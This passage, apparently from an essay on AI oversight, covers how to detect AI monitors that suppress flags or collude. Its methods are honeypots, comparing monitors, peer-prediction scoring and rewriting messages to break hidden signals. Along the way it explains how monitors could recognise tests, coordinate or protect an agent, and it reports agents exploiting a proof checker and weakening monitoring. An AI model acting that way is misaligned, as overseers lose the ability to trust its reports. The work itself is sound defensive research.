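If the overseer suppresses a share *q* = 0.1 of the planted flags, the chance of exposing it in *n* = 30 tests is 96 per cent. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests and reports those honestly, it suppresses only *q*(1 − *a*) of the planted flags. With *a* = 0.8, that is 2 per cent, and the chance of exposure in 30 tests falls to about 45 per cent. The company would need about 150 tests to raise the chance to 95 per cent.

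| Share of tests the overseer recognises | Chance of exposure in 30 tests | Chance of exposure in 150 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 79% | Over 99% |
| 80% | 45% | 95% |
| 95% | 14% | 53% |

Favouritism towards a single party is just as hard to detect. If a monitor suppresses every flag on one agent in fifty and reports honestly on the others, *q* is 0.02 when the company spreads its tests at random over all the agents. Thirty tests again have a 45 per cent chance of exposing the monitor. A company that already suspects a particular pair can concentrate its tests there. But if a monitor overlooks only one kind of violation, tests cannot expose it unless the company plants that kind.

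The formula also counts every missed test as suppression, though honest overseers miss things too. An honest monitor that misses 5 per cent of planted cases has a 79 per cent chance of missing at least one in 30. An equally capable monitor that suppresses a tenth of what it finds would miss 14.5 per cent. In 30 tests, the honest monitor would be expected to miss one or two and the dishonest one about four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 200 tests, they would be expected to miss 10 and 29, and the company could tell them apart with some confidence.

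When a monitor misses violations planted in a covert test, the tester still has to find out why. The TSA ran 20,000 covert tests at 450 airports between 2002 and 2007, but its inspectors didn't record why individual screeners had failed to spot weapons, according to a government report described in SecurityInfoWatch's *Congressman calls oversight of airport screening 'a waste of money'*. The TSA disputed the report. Without the reasons, an airport can't know whether to retrain its screeners, buy better scanners or investigate someone for taking bribes.

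Comparing covert tests with announced ones helps narrow down why an overseer fails. An overseer that lacks the necessary skill should fail both kinds equally often. One that does well only when it knows about the test has the skill but doesn't always use it, either from carelessness or because it is protecting someone. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that in a 1977 national study, laboratories made more errors on samples disguised as routine work than on declared tests. Those laboratories had no obvious reason to protect anyone, so the difference probably reflects extra care on the declared tests.

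### Fake evidence in Houston

Hundl and colleagues describe one of the fullest programmes of covert testing in any profession, at the Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police. Since 2015, a quality team separate from the center's laboratories has invented cases, with made-up suspects and addresses, and sent them through the police property room. For a drink-driving case, the team buys blood with a known alcohol content, removes the supplier's label and fills in the form an officer would normally complete. By 2018, the team aimed for invented cases to equal 5 per cent of each section's casework, or about 30 drug cases and 14 toxicology cases a month.

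From September 2015 to the end of 2018, analysts completed 901 of these cases, and the centre judged every result satisfactory. The analysts recognised 51 as tests. In another 40, firearms examiners knew they were taking part in a blind check of a colleague's conclusions, which leaves 810 cases that nobody is known to have recognised. A sample of that size would have had a 98 per cent chance of including at least one serious mistake if analysts made one in every 200 cases, but only about a one-in-three chance if they made one in every 2,000.

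The centre's definition of "satisfactory" was fairly generous. For example, finding no fingerprints on an object still counted as satisfactory if the analyst had used the right techniques in the right order, because a touched object doesn't always keep a print. The tests uncovered some lapses. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box for fingerprint work on a drug package, and the drug analysis went ahead without it. The centre added another person to check for the tick.

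The testers caused some of the surprising results. One analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine, because the quality team had contaminated it. Someone who trusted the answer key would have blamed the analyst. An organisation therefore has to investigate a failed test before it punishes anyone.

Examiners who recognised a test often did so from small details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection, and another found fingerprints on parts of a crowbar that nobody would normally hold. The quality team responded by writing with the non-dominant hand and using drugs and guns that the police were about to destroy. Several officers also agreed to let the team submit requests in their names.

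To encourage analysts to expose weak tests, the centre gave them a gift card for each test they correctly identified and charged them a dollar for each wrong guess. Hundl and colleagues say that this also made the analysts unusually alert to the programme. The count of 51 may still be too low, since an analyst could recognise a test and say nothing.

The results are good evidence that a laboratory can disguise most of its tests from experienced staff. They are weaker evidence about collusion, because the analysts had no relationship with the invented suspects and nothing to gain by reporting a lower alcohol level. Testing whether the analysts would protect someone would require a case involving a person they wanted to protect.

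*Blind testing in firearms* reports that scholars have criticised declared tests as too easy. Disguised tests can also be too easy. An overseer who catches every obvious violation may still let subtle ones pass, and missing those is easiest to excuse as an honest mistake.

### Airport screeners who knew who was coming

Trying to smuggle a weapon past a checkpoint tests more of the system than showing a bomb image on a screen, because it checks the searches and the scanner as well as the person watching the display. But it needs a human tester, whom other people can recognise.

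At San Francisco airport, TSA officials and employees of Covenant Aviation Security, a private company, compromised nearly a year's worth of covert tests. The Jerusalem Post's *US airport officials cheated on screening tests* reports that they tracked the undercover agents on surveillance cameras and radioed descriptions of them to the checkpoints, sometimes including how the agents had hidden the contraband. Screeners could then find contraband they would otherwise have missed, so the results would have made the airport look safer than it was.

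Screeners in Jackson, Mississippi, received similar warnings in February 2004. According to AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing*, other TSA employees at the airport told them the testers' race and gender, which weapons the testers carried and where the weapons were hidden. The TSA employed both the screeners and the people who ran its undercover tests, so the colleagues who gave the warnings were protecting their own workplace from a bad result.

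Senior staff can also compromise a test. DHS Office of Inspector General (2009) investigated whether an email titled "Notice of Possible Security Test", sent by a TSA assistant administrator, had compromised covert tests by another government body. An official who sends such a message may believe that it improves security, because staff who expect a test pay more attention. But the testers then can't learn how screeners behave without a warning.

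Covert tests can produce alarming results when nobody warns the screeners. Investigators found security failures at eight airports in 2015 and blamed technology, procedures and human error, according to The Washington Times (2015). None of these causes requires collusion. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, later watched 26 of the TSA's covert tests and reported in *Aviation Security* that the TSA had become better at running them, but that a new process for fixing the weaknesses they exposed hadn't fully worked.

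### The stolen inspection lists at KPMG

An organisation can also check an overseer by re-examining a secret selection of its real cases. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks US audit firms this way. It selects some of a firm's audits, keeps the selection confidential until it notifies the firm, and then examines the auditors' working papers. It doesn't examine the firm's other audits, so the inspection deters bad work only if auditors don't know which audits will be inspected.

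In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 audits by KPMG, one of the largest audit firms. That rate of 46 per cent was up from 34 per cent the year before. *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order whose facts KPMG admitted, describes what the firm did next.

In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB official who had worked on inspections of its audits. Before leaving, he copied the list of KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year and its criteria for choosing them. He later testified that a senior partner told him, within days of his arrival, to remember where his pay came from. By the time he handed over the list, the firm had locked the working papers for all but two of the audits against changes. KPMG instead used the list to prepare some partners for the inspectors' questions.

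The next inspection list reached KPMG in March 2016. A second former PCAOB employee had joined KPMG, and a friend of hers still worked at the regulator. He had just learned that he would not be promoted, and had reacted angrily. He phoned her and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients on the new list.

KPMG had already issued its opinions on these companies' accounts, but this time it could still change the papers because its rules allowed 45 days to finish assembling the files. Senior staff reviewed the papers for seven banks on the list and proposed revisions, while telling colleagues that the work was routine. Inspectors had often criticised how KPMG checked the money that banks set aside for bad loans. In 2016 they made no comments on the main part of this work and singled out two of the bank audits as unusually good.

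After KPMG reported the affair, the PCAOB inspected ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in this area at six. If 60 per cent of such audits normally had deficiencies, the chance of finding none in seven inspections would be about 1 in 600. This estimate is rough because the PCAOB may not have picked the ten at random, but it shows how misleading the original results were. Revising a file after the opinion has gone out also does not help the investors who relied on that opinion.

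KPMG received another list, of 47 companies, in 2017 while the audits were still under way. Its staff warned some of the partners involved. One partner became suspicious about where the warning had come from, and her concerns reached the firm's management, which told the PCAOB. The leak was therefore discovered because of one partner's conscience rather than the inspectors' figures. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

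The leaks came through personal ties between the two layers. One person wanted to please a new employer, and another had a friend at the firm and a grievance against the regulator. Jobs for former overseers are among the hidden rewards that Tirole described, and here such a job gave the firm a way to obtain the test list. If inspectors had been required to wait longer before joining a firm they had inspected, the first list would have been less useful, but the wait wouldn't have prevented a leak by phone between friends.

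KPMG has since changed its rules so that staff must lock their files within two business days. If an overseer's records are final before anyone chooses which ones to examine, a leaked list can't help the overseer alter them, though the overseer can still prepare excuses, as KPMG's partners did in 2015. A company can make an AI monitor's logs unalterable immediately and draw its sample afterwards.

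### Planting bad actions for an AI monitor

A tester could make a honeypot from the backup case by editing the log of an ordinary session to show the agent deleting the restore test. The tester also has to change everything that depends on the deletion, such as the running time and the agent's summary. The tester then sends the altered log to the monitor through the normal queue, with the monitor's normal instructions. No real backup is at risk, because the deletion happens only in the log.

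The company could also ask an agent to carry out the deletion on an isolated copy of the system. This should produce a more natural log, but it puts the agent in Friday's position, because the agent knows which session is the test. The company can avoid this problem by replaying a harmful session it found earlier. Such sessions are realistic, but the company may have only a few, and all of them are cases that somebody noticed.

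Testing AI monitors takes less labour than testing people. The Houston centre concluded that a programme like its own needs at least two full-time staff, whereas a company can send a monitor thousands of planted sessions in a day. If the company uses a thousand copies of the same monitor with the same instructions, results from a few should apply to the rest. Human screeners differ, so an airport has to test many of them individually.

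The number of tests affects the monitor's behaviour as well as the measurement of it. Suppose that 100 real sessions in a million are harmful. If the company plants 30 more, a monitor that sees a harmful action can work out that it is probably real. If the company plants 900, nine harmful actions in ten are tests. A monitor that wants to avoid exposure then has a reason to flag them all, as Robinson did, even if it knows about the testing programme. That reason disappears if the monitor can tell individual tests apart from real sessions. Adding tests also won't change the behaviour of a monitor that doesn't care about exposure, but the tests should still detect it.

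If those 900 tests make nine in ten serious flags false, a human reviewer may assume that the tenth is false too. The company can remove most planted flags before they reach the reviewers and leave in a few to test whether the reviewers forward what they receive.

Most honeypots test whether a monitor notices and reports a bad action by an agent it has no connection to. A monitor could pass all of them and still protect a particular agent. Rahman notes that police departments have dealt with a similar problem by setting up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would try to sell protection. Those tests gave the officers something to gain by staying silent.

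A company can do the same by planting each bad action in two versions of a session. One version contains nothing else of interest. In the other, the agent has previously let the monitor's own mistakes pass, or the agent's summary mentions that a bad review would end the agent's service. If the monitor flags 95 per cent of the plain versions and 80 per cent of the others, lack of skill can't explain the difference. The company should also vary whether the action appears to come from the monitor's own model, since Khullar and colleagues found that a monitor's performance on other models' code did not reveal its leniency towards its own code.

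Developers could train the monitor on the tests it missed, but it might learn to flag those particular cases and little else. They would need new tests, made by people who hadn't seen the training examples, to find out whether it had improved in general.

### When the monitor recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to recognise that it is being tested. A model may report differently when it expects someone to check, as some evaluators in the peer-preservation experiments seemed to do. A company that gives its monitor obvious tests may therefore be measuring only how the monitor behaves under supervision.

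Suppose a monitor fails 2 per cent of its tests. If it recognises none of them as tests, it probably also suppresses or misses about 2 per cent of real flags. If it recognises 80 per cent and handles those perfectly, it fails 10 per cent of the rest, and that rate is the better guide to its ordinary work. If it recognises 95 per cent, the failure rate on the rest is 40 per cent. The company therefore can't use the test result to tell a good monitor from a very bad one without estimating how many tests the monitor recognises.

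That estimate has to come from the company's own tests, because the recognition rate depends on how well the tests are disguised. In one Houston programme, drug analysts recognised 11 per cent of their tests and toxicologists 3 per cent. The drug samples were harder to fake because the quality team at first had to use purchased chemicals that didn't look like street drugs. An AI monitor could likewise recognise most of one set of honeypots and hardly any of another.

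One way to estimate how often a monitor recognises tests is to show copies of it a mixture of real and planted sessions and ask which are tests. The answers on real sessions matter as much as those on planted ones. A monitor that labels 80 per cent of the planted sessions and 5 per cent of the real ones as tests can mostly tell them apart. If it labels about 80 per cent of both as tests, it is suspicious but cannot tell them apart, and its suspicion may even make it more honest in its daily work. The company should ask these questions separately from the scored tests, because asking could make the monitor look for signs of a test.

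A monitor that wanted to keep an advantage could give false answers. The company can also check the monitor's written reasoning for remarks that a session looks artificial, but a model may recognise a test without writing this down. Both methods are more likely to underestimate a dishonest monitor's recognition rate than to overestimate it. If the company raises its estimate to allow for this, it will need more tests, as the table of detection chances shows.

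Testers can make honeypots harder to recognize by building them from real sessions, sending them at ordinary times and including the untidy details of real work. They can then check the disguise by asking people who know the agents' work well to pick out the honeypots from a batch that also contains real sessions. If those people can do it, a capable monitor probably can too, but the monitor may notice something they missed even if they can't.

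The list of planned tests must also stay secret, because even a perfect imitation is useless if the monitor or the agents have seen the list. Agents that had seen it could behave well in any session that resembles a planned test. The airport and KPMG cases suggest keeping the list from anyone who would benefit from a good result, including the team that built the monitor. The list must also stay off any system that the agents or the monitor can read. This is a realistic concern now that two of OpenAI's agents have weakened parts of its internal monitoring.

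An outside evaluator could hold the list instead. Apollo, for example, could in principle plant cases when it tests OpenAI's safeguards, without telling the monitoring team which ones they were. Some OpenAI staff would still have to be able to identify the tests, to stop a planted alarm from shutting down real work. The company should keep that group as small as possible and record each time they open the list.

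## Comparing monitors to find suppressed flags

Planted cases work only if the monitor can't tell them from real ones. A company can avoid this problem by having several monitors read the same real sessions and comparing their flags. A monitor that withholds a flag then risks having another monitor raise it.

### Reading the same sessions separately

The company saves a fixed copy of each finished session so that every monitor reads the same log. The monitors run separately and can't see each other's flags, notes or reasoning. With access to the others' flags, a monitor could withhold only the flags that no other monitor had raised.

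A program then compares the flags. In the backup case, monitor A might flag the deleted restore test while monitor B lets the session pass. The program sends the case to a trusted reviewer, usually a person, who reads the log and decides whether the flag was justified. The reviewer shouldn't know which monitor raised the flag, because a reviewer who distrusts B might side with A too readily.

One dispute says little about B, so the company counts the true cases that each monitor let pass until there are enough to test.

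### More silences than the miss rate predicts

Suppose the reviewer has confirmed 40 of A's flags after a month. B flagged 24 of the same sessions but not the other 16. In earlier tests with planted cases, B missed 20 per cent, so an honest B should have missed about eight of the 40.

The binomial formula shows how unusual 16 would be. If a monitor misses each case with probability *m*, the chance that it misses exactly *k* of *n* cases is

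C(n, k) × mᵏ × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from *n*. With *n* = 40 and *m* = 0.2, the chances for 16 or more misses add up to 0.003. An honest monitor would do this badly in about one month out of 340.

The result depends heavily on the 20 per cent miss rate. If real cases are harder than the planted ones and B honestly misses 30 per cent of them, it would miss 16 or more in about one month out of nine. The reviewer's mistakes can also inflate B's miss rate. If eight of A's 40 flags were false alarms that the reviewer wrongly confirmed, and B was right to ignore them, then B missed only eight of 32 true cases, or 25 per cent. Testing many monitors also makes an unlucky result more likely. With 50 honest monitors, there is a 14 per cent chance that at least one will miss this many in a given month.

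The company can learn more by checking which agents B was silent about. Suppose 20 of the 40 cases came from one agent, and B stayed silent on 13 of those but only three of the other 20. If B's silences had nothing to do with the agent's identity, at least 13 of the 16 would fall on that agent only about once in 650 times. General weakness wouldn't explain this, but a blind spot could if the agent's harmful actions were of an unusual kind. To test for a blind spot, the company could plant the same kinds of action in other agents' sessions and see whether B flags them there.

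### Estimating what everyone missed

B also flagged six true cases that A had missed, which brings B's total to 30. Together the monitors found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 harmful actions. The overlap between them gives an estimate of how many harmful actions both missed.

A found 24 of B's 30 cases, or 80 per cent. If A also finds 80 per cent of all harmful actions, then its 40 cases are 80 per cent of 50. The general formula is

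estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

which here gives 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The monitors found 46, so about four went unseen. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in the next. With numbers as small as these, the true number of unseen cases could easily be anything from none to ten.

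The estimate can stay accurate even if one monitor is dishonest. If B had withheld half its flags at random, it would have reported about 15 true cases, and A would have found about 12 of them. The estimate would still be 40 × 15 / 12 = 50. But if B could see A's flags, it could report the 24 shared cases and withhold the six that A had missed. The estimate would then be 40 × 24 / 24 = 40, and the company would conclude that A had caught everything.

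Shared errors make the estimate too low. If there were another 20 harmful actions of a kind that neither monitor could recognise, the true total would be 70, but the monitors' counts, and therefore the estimate, would stay the same. The counts would also be the same if both monitors had recognised those 20 actions and agreed not to flag them.

The error can be large even if the monitors share only some of their blind spots. For example, if A misses 20 of 100 harmful actions and B misses 40, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses (similar to what Hossain and colleagues measured between leading models), the joint-miss formula gives about 18 actions that neither monitor catches. Together they catch 82, and both catch 58 of those, so the estimated total is 80 × 60 / 58, or about 83. The company would therefore believe it had missed about one harmful action instead of 18.

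The company can check the estimate against harmful actions it discovers in other ways, such as through a failed restore or a customer's complaint. If A misses 20 per cent of cases and B independently misses 40 per cent, both should miss about 8 per cent of any new set. If both missed the same five of 20 such cases, the chance of a result at least that bad would be about 1 in 55 if their misses were independent. The company should then suspect either a shared blind spot or a deal between the monitors.

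The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that when one instance of a model starts to misbehave in a particular situation, other instances are likely to follow. It recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different families.

### Rewarding agreement beyond chance

Developers can also train monitors by comparing their reports and rewarding agreement. Peer prediction scores a report by how well it predicts someone else's report on the same subject, so nobody needs to know the right answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005) for people who rate things like products and sellers.

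In their system, each rater reports only what they observed. The system turns this report into a forecast of another rater's report. It scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, under which people get the best average score by giving their true estimate.

For example, B might have an 80 per cent chance of raising a flag when A sees a harmful action and a 10 per cent chance when A sees none. The company treats a flag from A as a forecast that B will raise a flag with probability *f* = 0.8, and silence from A as a forecast of *f* = 0.1. A scores 1 − (1 − *f*)² if B raises a flag and 1 − *f*² if it doesn't. The table shows A's average score.

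| | A flags the session | A stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A saw a harmful action** | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| **A saw nothing harmful** | 0.42 | 0.91 |

Miller and colleagues showed that honesty is a Nash equilibrium, which means that each monitor does best by reporting what it saw if the other does the same. But if A and B both stay silent on every session, A's forecast is always close to correct, and it scores 0.99 each time. The two monitors therefore score higher by never flagging anything than by being honest.

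Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, tackled this problem for online workers who judge things like whether an image is objectionable. Workers who call every image clean without looking will all agree with each other. Dasgupta and Ghosh therefore reward a worker for agreeing with a colleague on the same task, but subtract the agreement they would expect anyway, based on the two workers' reports on other tasks.

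Suppose that half the sessions in a batch are harmful and that two monitors, A and B, are each right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 82 per cent of the sessions they both read. If the company compares A's report on one session with B's report on a different one, the reports match 50 per cent of the time. The monitors' score is the difference, 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. Two monitors that label every session harmless always match in both comparisons, so they score zero.

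Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that full effort and honest reports are an equilibrium under this rule, and that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. If there is some chance, however small, that a trusted person will report on any given task, honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium, even if the system can't identify the trusted person. A company could create that chance by having people judge a few randomly chosen sessions.

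The score is less useful when harmful actions are rare. If only one session in 100 were harmful, the same two monitors would score 0.013, because they would agree on most sessions anyway. Random variation could easily hide a difference that small. A company would have to score the monitors on a batch with many more harmful sessions, and it may have to plant some to get enough.

### When monitors coordinate their reports

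Subtracting the expected agreement exposes monitors that give every session the same answer, but not monitors that coordinate on something they can both see. If two monitors flag only the sessions that started on an even-numbered day, they agree on every session they both read. One monitor's report on a random session matches the other's report on another random session only half the time, so their score is 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50, higher than the honest monitors' 0.32. Reports that agree beyond chance may therefore have nothing to do with harm.

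A deal to protect one agent would be harder to notice. Suppose the agent is responsible for a fifth of the harmful sessions in the batch and none of the harmless ones. If neither monitor flags the agent's sessions and both report honestly on everything else, they still score 0.32. If A flags those sessions and B doesn't, the score falls to 0.25. Peer prediction therefore penalises a monitor for protecting the agent only when the other monitor doesn't protect it too.

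Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which people exploited peer-prediction payments by agreeing on uninformative reports. Burrell and Schoenebeck also tested several scoring methods on simulated and real peer-grading data. Most of the methods measured the quality of a student's grading poorly, and those that measured it best were highly vulnerable to strategic reports. Adding a statistical model of how students grade improved some methods on both counts. If these results carry over to AI monitors, a low score would be weak evidence that a particular monitor had lied.

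### Tests on language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to models that answer questions. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, then estimates it again after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert has read, called the source, scores

log P(other answer | source's answer) − log P(other answer)

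If reading the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20 to 40 per cent, the source scores log 2, or about 0.69. The idea is that someone who knows the subject can help predict other people's answers, including their mistakes.

The researchers trained a model with eight billion parameters (weights, whose number is a rough measure of a model's size) to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with 0.135 billion parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge with seven billion parameters.

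In a second set of tests, the researchers told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive, then tried to tell them apart. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were five to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. A company might therefore be able to use a small model it trusts to help compare large models it doesn't trust. But Qiu and colleagues proved their mathematical guarantees only for a participant that deceives alone, and they call collusion among participants a challenging problem that needs more research.

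Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, proposed a measure called total-variation mutual information, or TVD-MI. It follows the same logic as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule but works on free text. A language model reads two responses and decides whether they are about the same source, such as the same news article. Half the pairs are real and half are shuffled. The researchers estimate TVD-MI as

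share of real pairs recognised + share of shuffled pairs recognised − 1

If the model correctly labels 85 per cent of real pairs and 90 per cent of shuffled pairs, the estimate is 0.75. If it guesses at random, the estimate is zero. An agent that distorts or leaves out what it read usually makes its response harder to match with an honest one.

Robertson and Koyejo tested the measure on ten sets of translations, summaries and peer reviews. For each set, they told about 30 agents to be faithful, change the style, manipulate the content or make little effort. They measured how often a pair of faithful responses scored higher than a pair with one faithful and one manipulated or low-effort response. This rate, the AUROC, was between 0.70 and 0.77 for translations and summaries, but only 0.54 for peer reviews, where 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.73, compared with 0.66 when the same model judged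 quality with access to the original text.

Even an AUROC of 0.77 is far too weak to show that a monitor suppressed a flag, though it might be good enough for choosing which monitors to investigate. Robertson and Koyejo also didn't test agents that deliberately try to agree with each other, and they acknowledge that such agents could raise their scores without giving better answers.

Language models may agree for reasons other than honesty. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) compared the labels that different models gave to hateful, offensive and toxic text, among other material. The labels shared more information than random reports would, even after the study controlled for another set of labels from one of the models. Some of this agreement may reflect the truth and some may reflect the models' shared habits, and a peer-prediction score rewards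 both.

### An ordered chain or mutual checking

If overseers check each other, an overseer may see no point in working unless the others do. Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026), in *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, asked how an employer could prevent this. In their model, workers investigate related questions, and the employer knows only the answer to her own question. Neighbouring questions are likely to have the same answer, so she can pay workers when their reports match.

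Suppose an employer has two workers, investigating takes each of them one unit of effort, and neighbouring questions have the same answer 90 per cent of the time. A worker who guesses matches a neighbour half the time. The employer's own question is next to the first worker's, which is next to the second's. She could compare both workers with her own answer, or use a chain, checking the first worker herself and using that worker's report to check the second. She could also use mutual checking, which pays the first worker only if all three answers match, while the second still has to match only the first.

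| Arrangement | Expected pay if both work | Could both workers end up guessing? |
|---|---|---|
| The employer checks both | 4.81 | No |
| Chain | 4.50 | No |
| Mutual checking | 4.28 | Yes |

The chain costs less than checking both workers directly because the second worker's question is closer to the first worker's than to the employer's. Mutual checking costs even less because it uses more information about the first worker. But if the second worker guesses, investigating raises the first worker's expected pay by only 0.5, which is not enough to make up for the effort. The second worker also has no reason to investigate if the first is guessing. Both may therefore guess without having made a deal.

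Ichihashi and colleagues proved that an ordered chain is the cheapest arrangement that gives everyone good reason to work, whatever they expect those further down to do. Without such an order, two monitors that a developer trains by rewarding their agreement could both learn to guess. To avoid this, the developer could first train one monitor on cases that people have checked, then use its reports to train the next.

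The model leaves out collusion, so the result does not show that a chain resists it. If the first worker accepts a bribe to confirm the second's guesses, no one else in the chain checks those guesses. Ichihashi and colleagues suggest that employers might have to pay people higher in the chain enough to outbid the largest bribe from those they check, as in Tirole's model. A company could instead use a chain for rewards and compare all the monitors' flags to find suppressed ones.

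### What a hundred agents did about cheating

Cross-checking needs at least one overseer that reports a problem and someone who acts on the report. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that shows what can happen when no one acts on a report. In the experiment, 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematical problems and shared their results. They had instructions not to cheat, but none to report others.

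After the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, one of them found a weakness in the automated proof checker. Knowledge of it spread in about 27 minutes, and agents used it to claim the remaining 34 problems. Nine per cent of the agents exploited the weakness from the start, and another 5 per cent did so after first following the rules. Twenty-four per cent warned others or filed complaints, and 62 per cent never noticed.

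Of the 38 agents that knew about the weakness, 24 reported it. This is encouraging because copies of one model did not all behave alike, and a single report could have alerted a person. But nobody was watching the feedback channel as the reports came in, and the agents could not remove false proofs.

The experiment is weaker evidence about monitors that have a reason to protect an agent, because its agents were competing for problems. Reporting a rival's cheating upheld the rules, but it also served the agents' own interests. One agent began to investigate after losing a difficult problem to a rival.

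Training that rewards a group for its joint success may have the opposite effect. *Avalon-M1* (2026) tracked agents during such training and tested them in a simulated group cyberattack. The agents kept refusing to take part, but the share of runs in which any of them told the evaluations team fell from 77 per cent early in training to zero. For most of that time, agents still considered telling the team in their reasoning in at least 97 per cent of runs. In another scenario, reporting fell and then recovered. The study suggests that agents may have stopped reporting because training didn't reward it, but its experiments don't isolate the cause.

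If monitors learned to stay silent in this way, comparing them would reveal nothing, because none would raise a flag. This is another reason to score monitors only on the accuracy of their flags and to test them with planted cases after each round of training.

### The cost of a second monitor

A second monitor roughly doubles the computing needed to read every session, and its false alarms take up reviewers' time. In the earlier example, A catches 80 per cent of harmful actions and B catches 60 per cent. If a million sessions include 100 harmful ones, each monitor also flags 1,000 harmless sessions, and the monitors' errors are independent, the company can expect the following results.

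| Sessions that reviewers read | Harmful actions found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Those flagged by A | 80 | 1,000 |
| Those flagged by A or B | 92 | About 2,000 |
| Those flagged by both | 48 | About 1 |

To catch suppressed flags, the company has to read the sessions that only one monitor flags. Reading only the sessions that both flag would save almost all the reviewers' time, but either monitor could then suppress a case on its own by not flagging it. At six minutes per session, adding monitor B takes about 100 more hours of reading and finds 12 more harmful actions, or a little over eight hours for each.

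If the monitors' misses had a correlation of 0.5, B would catch only about two more harmful actions, and each would take around 45 hours of reading. The monitors' false alarms might also overlap, which would reduce the reading. The extra work could still be worthwhile if a missed action might destroy a company's data, but probably not for minor faults.

Qiu and colleagues estimate that one run of peer prediction on their 37,000 questions takes 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 for a single AI judge. According to *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025), the number of evaluations in the original TVD-MI method grows with the square of the number of models, so doubling the number of monitors quadruples the evaluations. Comparing simple flags takes much less computation because an ordinary program can do it.

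The company could save money by having B read a random tenth of the sessions, without telling A which ones. A would still risk exposure whenever it withheld a flag. But the company would collect only about four confirmed cases a month for testing B's failures to flag, instead of 40, so it would need ten months to gather as much evidence as it previously gathered in one. It could instead have both monitors read every session in which an agent can delete data or change security settings, and use random samples for the rest.

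## Rewriting what passes between layers

Comparing monitors' reports doesn't reveal collusion if all the monitors fail to flag the same cases. Monitors that run separately can't discuss what to let pass, but they read text by the same agent, and two phrasings that mean the same to a human reviewer could mean different things to a model. An agent might therefore be able to signal monitors to be lenient through its choice of words alone.

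A company can disrupt such signals by placing a trusted model or program, called a rewriter, between the layers to restate each message in new words without changing its meaning. In the backup case, the rewriter would restate the agent's summary before the monitor read it. It could also restate the monitor's feedback to the agent and any notes that one monitor leaves for the next.

Rewriting works only against collusion that depends on a signal. The evaluators in the peer-preservation experiments protected other models that had never asked for help. A rewriter can't make such an evaluator report what it sees or fix a blind spot.

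### Prisoners, wardens and censors

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks harmless. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) traces its scientific study to the "Prisoners' Problem", which Simmons posed in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but all their letters pass through a warden. If he notices a secret message, he will put them in solitary confinement, so they must hide their plans in innocent-looking letters. In an oversight stack, the agent and the monitor are the prisoners and the company is the warden.

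Simmons had a real problem in mind, which was classified at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report, for example, the number of missiles but not their locations. Each country had to make sure that the other's equipment couldn't secretly send out more information than the two had agreed.

A passive warden only reads the letters, while an active warden also changes them. Anderson and Petitcolas give the example of postal censors, who deleted lovers' X's from letters and moved the hands of watches in shipments. One censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied to ask whether father was dead or deceased. Few grieving relatives would have asked, so the reply suggested that the exact word mattered.

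### How much can get through

Suppose a text has many places where the writer can choose between two equally good phrasings. Each choice can carry one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the rewriter switches each phrasing with probability *f*, independently of the others, a standard result in information theory limits what survives to

1 − H(f)

bits per choice, where

H(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)

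measures the uncertainty that the rewriting adds. With *f* = 0.4, H(f) is 0.971, so at most 0.029 bits survive per choice.

| Chance that the rewriter switches a phrasing | Most bits that survive per choice | Most bits in 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 531 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 189 |
| 0.4 | 0.029 | 29 |
| 0.45 | 0.007 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The best probability of switching each phrasing is 0.5, because the new wording is then unrelated to the old. Switching every phrasing would be useless, because a receiver who knew about it could switch them all back. Making the new wording unrelated to the old is hard for a language model, because it reads the original while it writes and tends to reuse parts of it.

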